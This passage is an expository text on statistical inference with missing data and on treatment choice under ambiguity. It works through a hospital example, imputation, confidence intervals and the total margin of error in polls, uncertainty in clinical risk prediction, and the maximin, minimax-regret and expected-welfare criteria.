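Setting d to zero means assuming that data are missing at random, at least for averages. Analysts usually make this assumption within groups of patients who share recorded characteristics, such as age and severity, and then average over the groups.

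Everyone in the dispute accepts the assumption for well-run randomised trials, but they disagree about whether it holds for ordinary records and surveys. Economists became sceptical of it in the 1970s while studying wages. People take a job only if it pays more than the least they would accept, so observed wages are not typical of what everyone could earn. Similarly, if doctors tend to choose the treatment that suits each patient, observed outcomes will be better than those the same patients would have had on the other treatment. Both of the hospital's survival rates would then be too high, and the effect of B could be anywhere from −36 to +38 points.

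Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more background variables, because any difference between people who answer and people who do not is then more likely to show up in those variables. Little (2021), in *Missing Data Assumptions*, reports Rubin's view that sufficiently rich data often justify the assumption, but concedes that the observed data usually cannot show whether it holds.

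Manski replied in 2007 that this faith in additional variables has no general foundation. Researchers say they "control for" the reasons data are missing, but rarely explain what they mean. He also pointed out that outcomes can be missing at random given one set of variables but no longer so when the analyst adds more.

*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can happen. Its example is a Stockholm health survey that asked people about their sexual identity at intervals between 2010 and 2021. The researchers wanted to know whether people who first identified as non-heterosexual were more likely to report a different identity later, but many participants had dropped out by then. The researchers had nearly complete income data from official registers, and common advice would be to use them when filling in the missing answers.

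The researchers argue that including income in the analysis would be a mistake. Stigma may affect which identity people report, and it can also lower their income through discrimination in hiring. Parental leave also lowers income, and it may affect whether people answer the survey. Among people with the same low income, those who took no parental leave are more likely to owe that income to discrimination. Leave is therefore related to stigma within an income group, even if the two are otherwise unrelated, and this makes whether people answer the survey related to the identity they report. When the researchers included income, the estimated difference between the two groups consistently shrank. This fits their explanation, although nobody can verify the assumed causes from the survey alone.

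The same paper also supports part of Rubin's case. Apart from some special cases, if any set of recorded variables makes the assumption true, so does the set of all fully recorded variables that affect either the outcomes of interest or whether they are observed. A rich dataset can therefore help, but the analyst must choose variables for their causal role. A human or AI adviser who uses every column in the hospital's records may make the estimate worse. A suitable set may not exist, in which case variables that affect only whether an outcome is observed can increase the error. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis without those variables. They expect that careful thought about causes will usually leave researchers less confident in the assumption.

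Some estimates remain valid even when the assumption of ignorable missingness fails. Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2023), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, argue that valid conclusions often don't require this assumption in its classical form, and that researchers can sometimes use standard methods if they condition on the right variables or even discard more data. Each remedy still needs its own justification.

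### Filling in the gaps

Analysts often apply the missing-at-random assumption through imputation, which replaces missing values with invented ones. The US Census Bureau, for example, fills gaps in its labour survey by copying answers from people with similar characteristics. *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski, 2025) criticises imputation, particularly Rubin's recommendation of multiple imputation, in which the analyst draws several sets of invented values from an assumed distribution and combines the results.

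Rubin's case was largely practical. The builders of public databases know more about them than the users do, and once the builders have filled in the missing values, users can run any standard software. He accepted that the builders had to model those values correctly. Manski replies that they rarely have good reason to think they have. Drawing more sets of values brings the estimate closer to what the assumed distribution implies, which may be far from the truth. He quotes the Census Bureau's statement, in a document on another survey, that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

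The American poverty rate shows how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about missing data. In 2011, 38% of families in the labour survey had missing income data. Without any assumption about the missing data, the poverty rate could be anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%. This range is narrower than 38 points, presumably because many of these families reported enough income to show that they were not poor. The bureau's imputations gave a rate of 17.6%, which is right only if about 19% of the families whose status was unknown were poor. The survey does not show whether they were.

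The criticism applies to the assumption more than to the technique. An analyst could just as well impute lower survival to the missing patients and see what changes. If a user insists on one number and the analyst has no credible assumption, Manski suggests the midpoint of the worst-case range because it minimizes the largest possible error. For the hospital, the midpoints are 57% for A and 59% for B, compared with 60% and 80% in the records.

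### Choosing and recording the limit

Choosing d takes judgment, since no formula supplies it. Dominitz and Manski say that its credibility depends on context, and that past experience is a guide only if the evidence is good and circumstances have not changed much. In a survey, researchers can trace some of the people who did not answer and see how they differ from the rest. Counterfactual outcomes cannot be traced this way, but the hospital could learn about them by randomly offering B to some new patients who would normally be prescribed A. If 70% of those patients survived on B, compared with 80% of the patients for whom doctors chose B, the relevant gap would be about 10 percentage points.

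The existing records can also help show how large the effect of unrecorded differences would have to be. Suppose that, on the same treatment, the survival rate is 15 percentage points higher for mild cases than for severe ones. Even if every patient on B had been a mild case and every patient on A a severe one, severity would explain only 15 points of a 20-point gap. Unrecorded differences would have to explain at least the other 5 points to overturn the conclusion that B is better, and more if the two groups were less sharply divided.

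The analyst should write down d, and the reasons for it, before calculating the breakdown point. A useful entry for the hospital might read: "d = 0.15 for both treatments, because mild and severe cases differ by 15 points; B is better by 5 to 35 points; the conclusion fails if d exceeds 0.2." A doctor who thinks 0.15 is too small can then see whether the disagreement would change the conclusion. Publishing results for several values of d also helps, because readers then don't have to accept the analyst's choice.

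Manski describes choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance as "conflating science and advocacy", one of his types of incredible certitude. Outsiders can seldom prove that this has happened, but some signs are easy to check. A limit of 0.19 when the breakdown point is 0.2 deserves suspicion, especially if the reasons for it appeared after the results. So does a tight limit for one treatment and a loose one for the other without evidence that they differ, or a list of background variables that changed between the plan and the report. A reader can also ask what the analyst would have concluded if the same assumption had favoured A. A limit has no support if the only reason given for it is the answer it produces.

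## Adding sampling error, and telling one kind of interval from another

The hospital's bounds for treatment A, 42% and 72%, are calculated as if the proportions among its 1,000 patients exactly matched those in the population. Another 1,000 patients from the same population would have given slightly different bounds, so the analyst has to widen the range a little. The analyst also has to say what kind of interval the result is, because two numbers from an AI adviser could mean several different things.

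### Sampling error around the bounds

Each of the hospital's bounds is a simple proportion, 420 out of 1,000 for the lower one and 720 out of 1,000 for the upper. The standard error of a proportion q in a sample of n people is √(q(1 − q)/n), and it measures how far the sample figure typically strays from the population figure. It is 1.56 percentage points for the lower bound and 1.42 for the upper. The analyst then moves each bound outwards by some multiple c of its standard error:

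interval = (lower bound − c × its standard error) to (upper bound + c × its standard error)

The right c depends on whether the interval should contain the whole identified set or just the true value in 95% of samples, a distinction Imbens and Manski (2004) drew in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*. A c of 1.96 is always enough for the whole set and gives the hospital an interval of 38.9% to 74.8%. For the true value, 1.645 is enough here, and the interval is 39.4% to 74.3%.

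The second interval is shorter because the true value cannot be near both ends at once. Suppose A's true survival rate is 72%. The interval then misses it if the estimated upper bound comes out too low. It could also miss if the estimated lower bound rose from 42% to above 72%, but that is about 19 standard errors away, so the analyst can ignore it and put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. An interval for the whole set has to be longer because it must cover both ends.

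Imbens and Manski say the choice of interval depends on the application. The hospital is concerned with one true survival rate, so the shorter interval is enough. An analyst who plans to test a decision against every state of nature has more reason to use an interval that covers the whole set.

The shortcut fails when the identified set is very narrow. With no missing outcomes, moving each end by 1.645 standard errors would cover the truth in only 90% of samples. Worse, an analyst with a few missing outcomes could report a shorter interval than one with complete data. Imbens and Manski therefore choose c to solve

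Φ(c + Δ/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Δ is the width of the estimated range, s is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When Δ is many times s, c is 1.645. When Δ is zero, c is 1.96. If a trial group of 1,000 patients had a survival rate of about 60% and only 10 missing outcomes, c would be 1.74.

This recipe suits most missing-data bounds, because the estimated upper bound can never fall below the lower one. With other kinds of bounds, the two estimates can cross. Suppose separate experiments put the lower end at 56% and the upper end at 50%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Moving each end outward by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval of 52.7% to 53.3%, which looks very precise even though the two estimates contradict each other. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially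 Identified Parameters*, adds a second interval around the average of the two ends (weighted by their standard errors if these differ) and reports everything that either interval contains. In this example, the result is 50.2% to 55.8%. The analyst should still ask which assumption made the ends cross.

With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the hospital's interval for the true value would run from 41.7% to 72.2%, barely wider than the bounds.

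Sampling error also lowers a breakdown point. When the analyst assumed that missing and observed survival rates differed by at most 0.15, B was better by 5 to 35 points. The standard error at each end is about 3 points, so the 95% interval is 0.1 to 39.9 points. B is still ahead, but the lower end is now almost zero, so the breakdown point has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.15.

### An election poll with a 1.4% response rate

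When a survey has a low response rate, sampling error can be a tiny part of the total error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalysed a national poll conducted by the *New York Times* and Siena College from 28 June to 2 July 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of 1.36%. Donald Trump had 49% and Joe Biden 41%, which gives Trump 54.4% of those who chose one of the two. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, or 2.5 before allowing for the poll's design and weighting.

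If the analyst assumes nothing about the people who did not answer, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski wanted one figure that combined this uncertainty with sampling error. They used the mean squared error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. They took its largest value over all the states of nature and called the square root the total margin of error. For a response rate r and n respondents, an estimate at the midpoint of the worst-case range has

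total margin of error = ½ √(r²/n + (1 − r)²)

The first term under the root comes from sampling and is about 0.0000001 for this poll. The second comes from nonresponse and is about 0.97. The result for Trump is 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points.

Dominitz and Manski then tried assumptions about the non-respondents. One was that between 30% and 70% of them supported Trump, since about two-thirds of registered voters identify with a party and these split almost evenly. Another was that supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer polls, and that Trump's support was therefore up to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents.

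| Assumption about Trump's support among non-respondents | Range before sampling error | Estimate and total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 99.4% | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 30.3% to 69.8% | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Up to 10 points lower than among respondents | 44.6% to 54.4% | 49.5% ± 5.1 |
| Same as among respondents | 54.4% | 54.4% ± 1.3 |

The last row uses the pollsters' own assumption. Pollsters would report a margin of 2.5 points because they multiply by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. The total margin of error has no such multiplier, so the row shows 1.3. Without the multiplier, the margin in the third row is about four times the margin in the last. Multiplying the total margin by 1.96, which Dominitz and Manski suggest as an option, makes little sense when most of the margin is bias. It would give a margin of 97 points in the first row.

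The total margin is also not a confidence interval. Under the third assumption, Imbens and Manski's method gives a 95% interval of about 42.5% to 56.5%, somewhat wider than 49.5% plus or minus 5.1 percentage points.

The conclusion that Trump led among all registered voters who preferred one of the two has a breakdown point of about 4.5 points. If his support was lower among non-respondents than among respondents by more than that, Biden was ahead. The 2.8-point margin does not measure whether a gap that large was plausible. In May the *New York Times* had reported state polls with a response rate of about 1% under a headline that Trump led in five key states, and mentioned the low response only near the end.

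A pollster could fairly object that past polls have missed by much less than 49 points. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a series of blog posts, describes a study by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman of 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about twice what the reported margins implied, or roughly 3.5 points instead of 1.8 for a poll of 800 people.

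This record makes a limit of a few points far more believable than no limit, but it doesn't support doubling every published margin. *Survey Statistics* passes on a reader's point that small, careful random samples tend to have less total error than huge samples of volunteers, even though the volunteer samples' published margins are smaller. A result by Xiao-Li Meng explains why. If willingness to answer is even slightly related to the answer, the ratio of true to reported error grows with the square root of the number of people not surveyed. Random sampling makes that relationship small enough to cancel the growth, but only if the people in the sample respond.

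### Five intervals that look alike

Suppose an AI adviser says that survival on A is "between 57% and 63%". The statement could describe at least five different things.

The interval could be an identified set, computed from the records and an assumption about the patients who took B. In that case it doesn't account for sampling error.

The interval could be a confidence interval. The usual 95% interval around the 60% survival rate of the 700 patients who took A is 56.4% to 63.6%. If its assumptions hold, the method produces intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. This interval applies to all the hospital's patients only if the outcomes on A are missing at random.

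To compute a Bayesian credible interval, an analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed before seeing the data. They update it with the data and report a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The data can update beliefs about unobserved outcomes only through assumptions that link them to observed ones. Suppose the analyst thinks that the patients who took B could have had any survival rate from 0% to 100% on A, all equally likely. With 100,000 records, the credible interval for A is about 43% to 71%. If the analyst considers only rates between 50% and 70% possible, all equally likely, the same records give an interval of about 57% to 63%. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers seldom have a credible basis for choosing such a prior. A Bayesian could reply that setting the limits in a bounded-variation assumption also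 takes judgement, but assuming only limits is weaker than assuming a full distribution.

Conformal prediction gives a range for the outcome of one new case. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. The analyst sets aside 99 patients not used to build the model and ranks the errors in their predicted stays by size. If the 90th smallest error is 4 days, the analyst puts 4 days either side of every new prediction, so a patient with a predicted stay of 7 days gets a range of 3 to 11. At least 90% of such ranges will contain the actual stay, as long as the new patients come from the same population as the 99. This holds even for a poor model, but its ranges will be wide. For an outcome such as survival, the method returns a set of labels, which may be "survives", "dies" or both.

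The 90% is an average over patients, so coverage can be lower for a minority group and higher for everyone else. The method also needs recorded outcomes to calculate the errors. If the 99 patients took A because their doctors chose it, the guarantee doesn't extend to patients whose doctors would have chosen B.

Finally, the range could come from repeated runs. The hospital might ask an AI adviser the same question 50 times, or refit a statistical model on 50 different samples, and report the spread of the answers. If every run assumes that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, the answers may agree closely and all be wrong.

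| Interval | What it covers | What it leaves out | Do more data of the same kind shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified set | Every value that fits the data and the assumptions | Sampling error; false assumptions | No |
| Confidence interval | The true value, in a stated share of repeated samples | False assumptions | Yes, but only down to the identified set, which may be a single point |
| Bayesian credible interval | The true value, with a stated probability given the prior and the data | A bad prior or model | Only as far as the data bear on the quantity |
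| Conformal prediction set | The outcome of a new case, in a stated share of cases | Counterfactual outcomes; changes in the population; coverage within a particular group | Somewhat, until only the natural variation between similar cases remains |
| Spread of repeated runs | The variation from one run to another | Every error that the runs share | More training data often do; more runs only measure the spread better |

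A range that a language model writes may not be any of these kinds of interval, and its coverage is unknown until someone checks it against outcomes.

### Clinical risk calculators

Doctors already use software that estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's characteristics, and most of it gives a single number. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that developers should add an interval. CRASH, a tool for patients with a traumatic brain injury, already includes one. It estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months for a hypothetical 54-year-old, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high across the whole interval, so the uncertainty may not matter much to the doctor.

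In other cases, sampling error matters. Riley and colleagues built two models of the same kind to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. They measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which redraws patients at random from the dataset, refits the model, and repeats this thousands of times to show how much each person's estimate varies. The smaller model gave one patient an estimated risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that a different sample of 500 patients might have put the same person at low or very high risk.

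A model can perform well across a whole population and still give very uncertain predictions for individuals. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes models fitted to 456 patients. Their predictions matched observed risks fairly consistently across samples, but the intervals around some individuals' predicted risks ran from about 0% to 100%.

Riley and colleagues argue that showing the uncertainty helps regulators and guideline writers decide whether to endorse a model, and reveals whether the estimates are much less reliable for some groups of patients than for others. It can also help doctors answer when a patient asks how sure they are, though the researchers don't want doctors to present intervals to every patient by default.

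In their prostate cancer example, a man will have a biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. His risk under the fitted model is 5.1%, so he should have one. But the bootstrap estimates are lopsided, and their average is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. If he wants the best expected result, he needs only that average and can ignore the width of the interval. The width matters when he is deciding whether to get another test or better data before choosing.

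### How many similar patients stand behind a prediction

Another way to express sampling error is to convert it into a number of people. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed this measure, and Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended it to machine-learning models. They ask how many patients with the same characteristics a doctor would have to observe directly to estimate the risk equally precisely. For a predicted risk p,

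effective sample size = p(1 − p) ÷ (standard error of p)²

A predicted risk of 20% with a standard error of 4 percentage points is as precise as a rate observed in 0.16 ÷ 0.0016 = 100 similar patients. A rough calculation from the intervals above gives about 80 patients for the CRASH prediction and about 11 for the 24% risk from the small heart-attack model.

Thomassen and colleagues fitted five types of model to data from 23,034 American heart-attack patients. The models were about equally good at telling patients who died from patients who survived. Yet the median effective sample size was 2,532 for logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Even with logistic regression, one patient's prediction was only as precise as an estimate from 12 similar patients.

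The measure is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct, which explains much of the gap. Logistic regression applies one formula to every patient, so each patient's record helps to estimate the risk of all the others. For some patients with extremely low predicted risks, the effective sample size was larger than the entire dataset. A large effective sample size may therefore result as much from a strong assumption as from plentiful data.

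Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured what such figures omit. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. They then repeated this with larger training samples drawn from synthetic data modelled on real patients. When the models differed only in the random sample used to train them, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000.

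The researchers also varied the type of model, how they measured the tumour and handled missing values, and which hospital supplied the training patients. With 10,000 training patients, the average span was then 39 points, and one patient's was 99. If doctors operated whenever the predicted risk was at least 10%, an average of 11% of the models would lead to a different decision from the majority for a given patient, compared with 1% when only the random sample varied. Larger training sets hardly reduced that 11%.

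Similar choices affect real prescriptions. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million patients in England could be misclassified as needing statins, depending on which model is used. Most of these misclassifications depend on whether the model accounts for the trend in heart disease over time.

Trying more models doesn't solve an identification problem, since all of them may learn from the same incomplete records. Riley and colleagues warn that their intervals may be unreliable if the data don't represent the patients for whom doctors will use the model. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients with identical recorded characteristics, of whom 7,000 took A and 60% of those survived. A calculator could report a 60% chance of survival on A, with a 95% interval of 58.9% to 61.1% and an effective sample size of 7,000. The worst-case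 bounds on survival if the whole group took A would still be 42% and 72%. For the 3,000 who took B, the patients a doctor would consider switching to A, the records are consistent with any survival rate on A from 0% to 100%.

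## Choosing a treatment when the bounds do not settle which is better

Based on the hospital's records, survival is between 42% and 72% on A and between 24% and 94% on B. Suppose that these bounds are exact, as they almost would be with 100,000 records, and that nobody can defend an assumption that narrows them. The hospital still has to choose a treatment for its next patients. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for such a choice, and with these bounds they lead to different choices.

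All of them need a list of available actions, a list of states of nature, and the welfare w(c, s) that each action c would produce in each state s. Here welfare is the survival rate. A state consists of one survival rate for A and one for B, and any pair within the two ranges is possible.

### Discarding dominated actions

One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of nature and better in at least one. Suppose the hospital also stocks an old treatment that saves 35% of patients. A saves at least 42% in every state, so it dominates the old treatment. The hospital can therefore drop the old treatment, even though the old treatment would do better than B if B saved only 24%.

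Neither A nor B dominates the other. But if the hospital accepts that missing and observed survival rates differ by at most 15 percentage points, B is ahead by at least 5 points in every remaining state, and the hospital needs no further criterion. Comparing the two treatments' ranges can miss dominance. If B's survival rate were always 5 points higher than A's, B would dominate even though its range of 47% to 77% would overlap with A's.

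Decision theorists agree about this step, but its result depends on which states the decision maker lists. Dominitz and Manski point out that a decision maker who leaves out realistic states will wrongly discard some actions, and one who includes unrealistic states will wrongly keep some.

No criterion for choosing among the remaining actions is best in every state. Manski concludes that a planner can call such a choice reasonable but not optimal.

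### Three criteria

The oldest criterion, which dates from the 1700s, is to maximise expected welfare. The decision maker gives each state s a subjective probability π(s) and chooses the action with the highest average:

expected welfare of c = sum over all states of π(s) × w(c, s)

If the hospital considers every value in each range equally likely, the expected survival rates are the midpoints, 57% for A and 59% for B, so the hospital chooses B.

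Abraham Wald studied the maximin criterion in a 1950 book. The decision maker finds the lowest welfare each action could produce and chooses the action with the highest minimum, without using probabilities. A saves at least 42% of patients and B at least 24%, so the hospital chooses A.

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst cases. He suggested the criterion that became known as minimax regret. The regret of an action is the welfare it loses compared with the best action in the same state:

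regret of c in s = highest welfare of any available action in s − w(c, s)

The decision maker finds the largest possible regret for each action and chooses the action with the smallest. The hospital would most regret choosing A if A saved 42% and B would have saved 94%, a loss of 52 points. It would most regret choosing B if B saved 24% and A would have saved 72%, a loss of 48 points. The second loss is smaller, so the hospital chooses B.

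| Criterion | Figure compared | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare, equal weights | Average survival | 57% | 59% | B |
| Maximin | Lowest survival | 42% | 24% | A |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (points) | 52 | 48 | B |

Expected welfare with equal weights and minimax regret agree here, as they do whenever the choice is between two treatments whose ranges do not depend on each other. If L and U are the lower and upper bounds, B has the smaller maximum regret when U_A − L_B < U_B − L_A. This rearranges to L_A + U_A < L_B + U_B, so B also has the higher midpoint, which is its expected welfare under equal weights.

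The midpoint rule can favour a treatment because little is known about it. An untried treatment has a range of 0% to 100% and a midpoint of 50%, so both criteria would prefer it to a treatment known to save 45% of patients. Most doctors would object, probably because they know that most untested treatments fail. The remedy is to include that knowledge in the range or the probabilities.

The choice of criterion also matters less as the range narrows. If missing and observed survival rates differ by at most d, A saves at least 0.6 − 0.3d of patients and B at least 0.8 − 0.7d. B's minimum is higher when d is below 0.5, so maximin also picks B. The hospital therefore needs to choose between criteria only if it thinks the two groups' survival rates on the same treatment might differ by 50 points or more.

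### Dividing the patients

Suppose that instead of giving every patient the same treatment, the hospital can give B to a share δ of them, chosen by lottery, and A to the rest. If A is better, the hospital's regret comes from the patients who got B and is at most (U_A − L_B)δ, or 0.48δ. If B is better, its regret comes from the patients who got A and is at most (U_B − L_A)(1 − δ), or 0.52(1 − δ).

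As δ rises, the first of these amounts grows and the second shrinks. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible where they are equal:

share given B = (U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

For the hospital this is 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.48) = 0.52. The largest regret is then 0.48 × 0.52, or about 25 points, compared with 48 if everyone gets B. With worst-case bounds on two treatments, the denominator is always 1, so dividing the patients this way keeps the largest regret at or below 25 points.

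Assumptions that favour B raise its share until B dominates A, when everyone gets it.

| Limit d | Survival on A | Survival on B | Share given B | Largest regret (points) | Largest regret if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 42% to 72% | 24% to 94% | 52% | 25.0 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 48% to 72% | 52% to 94% | 70% | 13.9 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 51% to 69% | 59% to 94% | 81% | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 54% to 66% | 66% to 94% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

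At a limit of 0.3, dividing the patients reduces the largest regret by only about 2 points. A hospital could reasonably decide that this is too little to justify a lottery.

The other two criteria give every patient the same treatment. Maximin gives everyone A, because each patient moved to B lowers the survival rate that the hospital can guarantee. Maximising expected welfare gives everyone B, because that produces the highest average survival rate. But it can also split patients between the treatments if the hospital cares more about a lost point of survival when survival is low, as it does if its welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate. Under minimax regret, the same change reduces B's share from 52% to 45%, because B's survival rate might be very low.

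### The case for diversifying

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) illustrates the argument with an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone in a community catches it, and anyone who goes untreated dies. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for an experiment.

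If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everybody lives or everybody dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half survive. The community can spread the risk this way, but an individual can't, because each person takes only one treatment. Manski compares the agency to an investor who holds both stocks and bonds to avoid a large loss on either.

An agency that thinks the two treatments are equally likely to work expects half the community to survive whether it gives everyone the same treatment or divides people between the two. The case for dividing therefore depends on how much worse the agency considers the death of everyone than the death of half. Manski accepts that one can reasonably argue for either plan.

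He thinks the case is stronger when patients fall ill at different times, because treating the early patients then acts as an experiment. X-pox illustrates this poorly because exactly one treatment works, so giving all the early patients the same one would reveal just as much. The hospital is a better example. If it gave B to all of its next 1,000 patients and 60% survived, it still would not know whether A was better, because survival on A could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. If it assigned both treatments by lottery and followed every patient, it would learn both survival rates, apart from sampling error.

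### Objections to maximin

A maximin choice can depend entirely on one remote possibility. B's survival rate would be as low as 24% only if all 700 patients who took A would have died on B, including the 420 who survived on A. Yet 80% of the patients who did take B survived. Under maximin, the hospital would still choose A, however unlikely it thinks this worst case is.

Manski (2018), in *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty*, adds a third state to the x-pox example, in which neither treatment works. Giving each treatment to half the community had been best under both maximin and minimax regret. It is still best under minimax regret, because the agency's choice makes no difference in the new state and so causes no regret there. But everyone dies in that state whatever the agency does, so every division is now equally good under maximin, and the criterion no longer gives the agency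 any guidance.

Maximin makes more sense when a decision maker must stay above a fixed minimum. Suppose an island needs at least 40% of its normal water supply to avoid deaths. A source that always provides at least 42% is better than one that might provide either 24% or 94%.

Like maximin, minimax regret depends on extreme states, but it considers extremes in both directions rather than only the bad ones. The hospital's figures of 52 and 48 points are the two ends of the worst-case range for the effect of B over A. Anyone who rejects maximin because its worst case is far-fetched should also check whether the states behind the largest regrets are plausible.

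### Objections to expected welfare

The hospital's choice of B under expected welfare depends on probabilities that it cannot correct using its records. With equal weights, it expects that 50% of the patients who took A would have survived on B. If it expected 45% instead, B's average would be 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 55.5%, below A's 57%, and the hospital would choose A. The choice changes from B to A when the expected share falls below about 47%.

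Supporters of expected welfare can reply that ignoring what doctors believe is worse. Evidence from similar drugs might make 24% survival on B very unlikely without ruling it out. That evidence affects the choice under expected welfare, but under maximin or minimax regret it has no effect unless it rules out a state.

They can also appeal to a theorem that Savage published in 1954. It shows that a person whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected welfare under some set of probabilities. Manski answers that such theorems offer a way to interpret choices but do not prescribe them. Savage's conditions do not determine which probabilities to use, so two hospitals could both satisfy them and still choose different treatments based on the same records.

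A hospital that cannot settle on one set of probabilities can report the threshold at which the choice of treatment changes. Doctors may find it easier to say whether more than 47% of the patients who took A would have survived on B than to give an exact percentage.

### Objections to minimax regret

Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose one of two viruses is causing an epidemic, and a health agency does not know which. The table shows the average years of life that each treatment would add.

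| Treatment | First virus | Second virus | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| c | 12 | 0 | – | 8 |

With only a and b available, the agency chooses b. When c becomes available, the agency chooses a, even though a and b work as before. If the first virus is responsible, c would add 12 years, so b would fall 10 years short of the best treatment. This makes b look worse than a.

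Many decision theorists consider such a reversal irrational. It violates a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies this condition because it ranks a above b with or without c. Expected welfare also satisfies it. With equal weights on the two viruses, expected welfare ranks b above a in both cases, although it would choose c if c were available.

Manski's defence of minimax regret suggests a reply. He values a small maximum regret because it keeps the decision close to the best possible one in every state. The best decision depends on which options are available, so adding c changes how much the agency would lose by choosing b. This explains the reversal, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a comparison of a and b should depend only on their results.

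The reversal also means that whoever prepares the list of options, human or AI, could change the recommendation by adding a treatment that nobody wants. An option dominated by another available action can't do this, because it never raises the best result in any state. The risk comes from options like c that are excellent in one state and useless in another. The hospital should therefore fix its list of treatments before anyone calculates regret, just as it should fix d before anyone calculates a breakdown point.

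### Giving similar patients different treatments

Manski reports that people accept diversification for investments but often object to it for patients. Two patients with identical records would receive different treatments, and one might die as a result. This seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment.

He replies that the principle has two versions, one applying before the lottery and one after. The hospital meets the first because all patients have the same chance of receiving a given treatment, but it doesn't meet the second because they then receive different treatments. Societies already accept such unequal results in jury service, random airport screening and the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War. Doctors also accept randomised trials when they do not know which treatment is better, and minimax regret divides the patients only in that situation.

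The comparison with trials is incomplete, because most trials enrol only volunteers. A hospital that assigned all its patients by lottery would have to ask for their consent or justify not asking. A patient who strongly prefers B might reasonably refuse A, particularly since B is the minimax-regret choice when everyone must have the same treatment. If many patients refused, the hospital would also learn less from the lottery.

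Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, names two exceptions to the finding that minimax regret always divides people between policies when the better one is uncertain: a moral rule against dividing them and a large fixed cost. If B required a new operating theatre, the hospital might do better to build it and give everyone B, or not build it and give B to no one.

### Approving drugs in stages

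The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves or rejects a new drug after a series of trials. Only trial participants can take the drug before the decision, and afterward either any doctor can prescribe it or none can. Doctors may later notice the harm if the FDA wrongly approves a drug, but a wrong rejection is usually permanent because use of the drug stops and no further evidence appears.

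In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) proposes that a planner divide each year's patients between the new drug and the existing treatment to minimise maximum regret, and update the division as results arrive. He calls this the adaptive minimax-regret rule.

If the planner already knows that the existing treatment produces welfare α, and the new drug's welfare lies between L and U, the formula becomes

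share given the new drug = (U − α) ÷ (U − L)

Manski applies it to an invented life-threatening disease. Welfare is the number of years a patient lives in the five years after treatment. With the existing treatment, 20% of patients die in the first year and another 5% of the original group die in each later year, so the average is 3.5 years. With the new drug, 10% die in the first year and another 2% of the original group die in each later year, so the average is 4.3 years. At the start, the planner knows only that the new drug's average lies between 0 and 5 years.

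| Year | Possible average with the new drug (years) | Share given the new drug | Largest regret (years per patient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

The share falls slightly after the first year even though the new drug has halved first-year deaths. The deaths that did occur rule out the best possible average of 5 years, and the survivors rule out the lowest averages. The first change lowers the share slightly more than the second raises it.

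The rule also limits harm in this example. If everyone given the new drug had died within a year, the first year's patients would have lived 1.05 years less on average than on the existing treatment. The planner would then have stopped using the drug.

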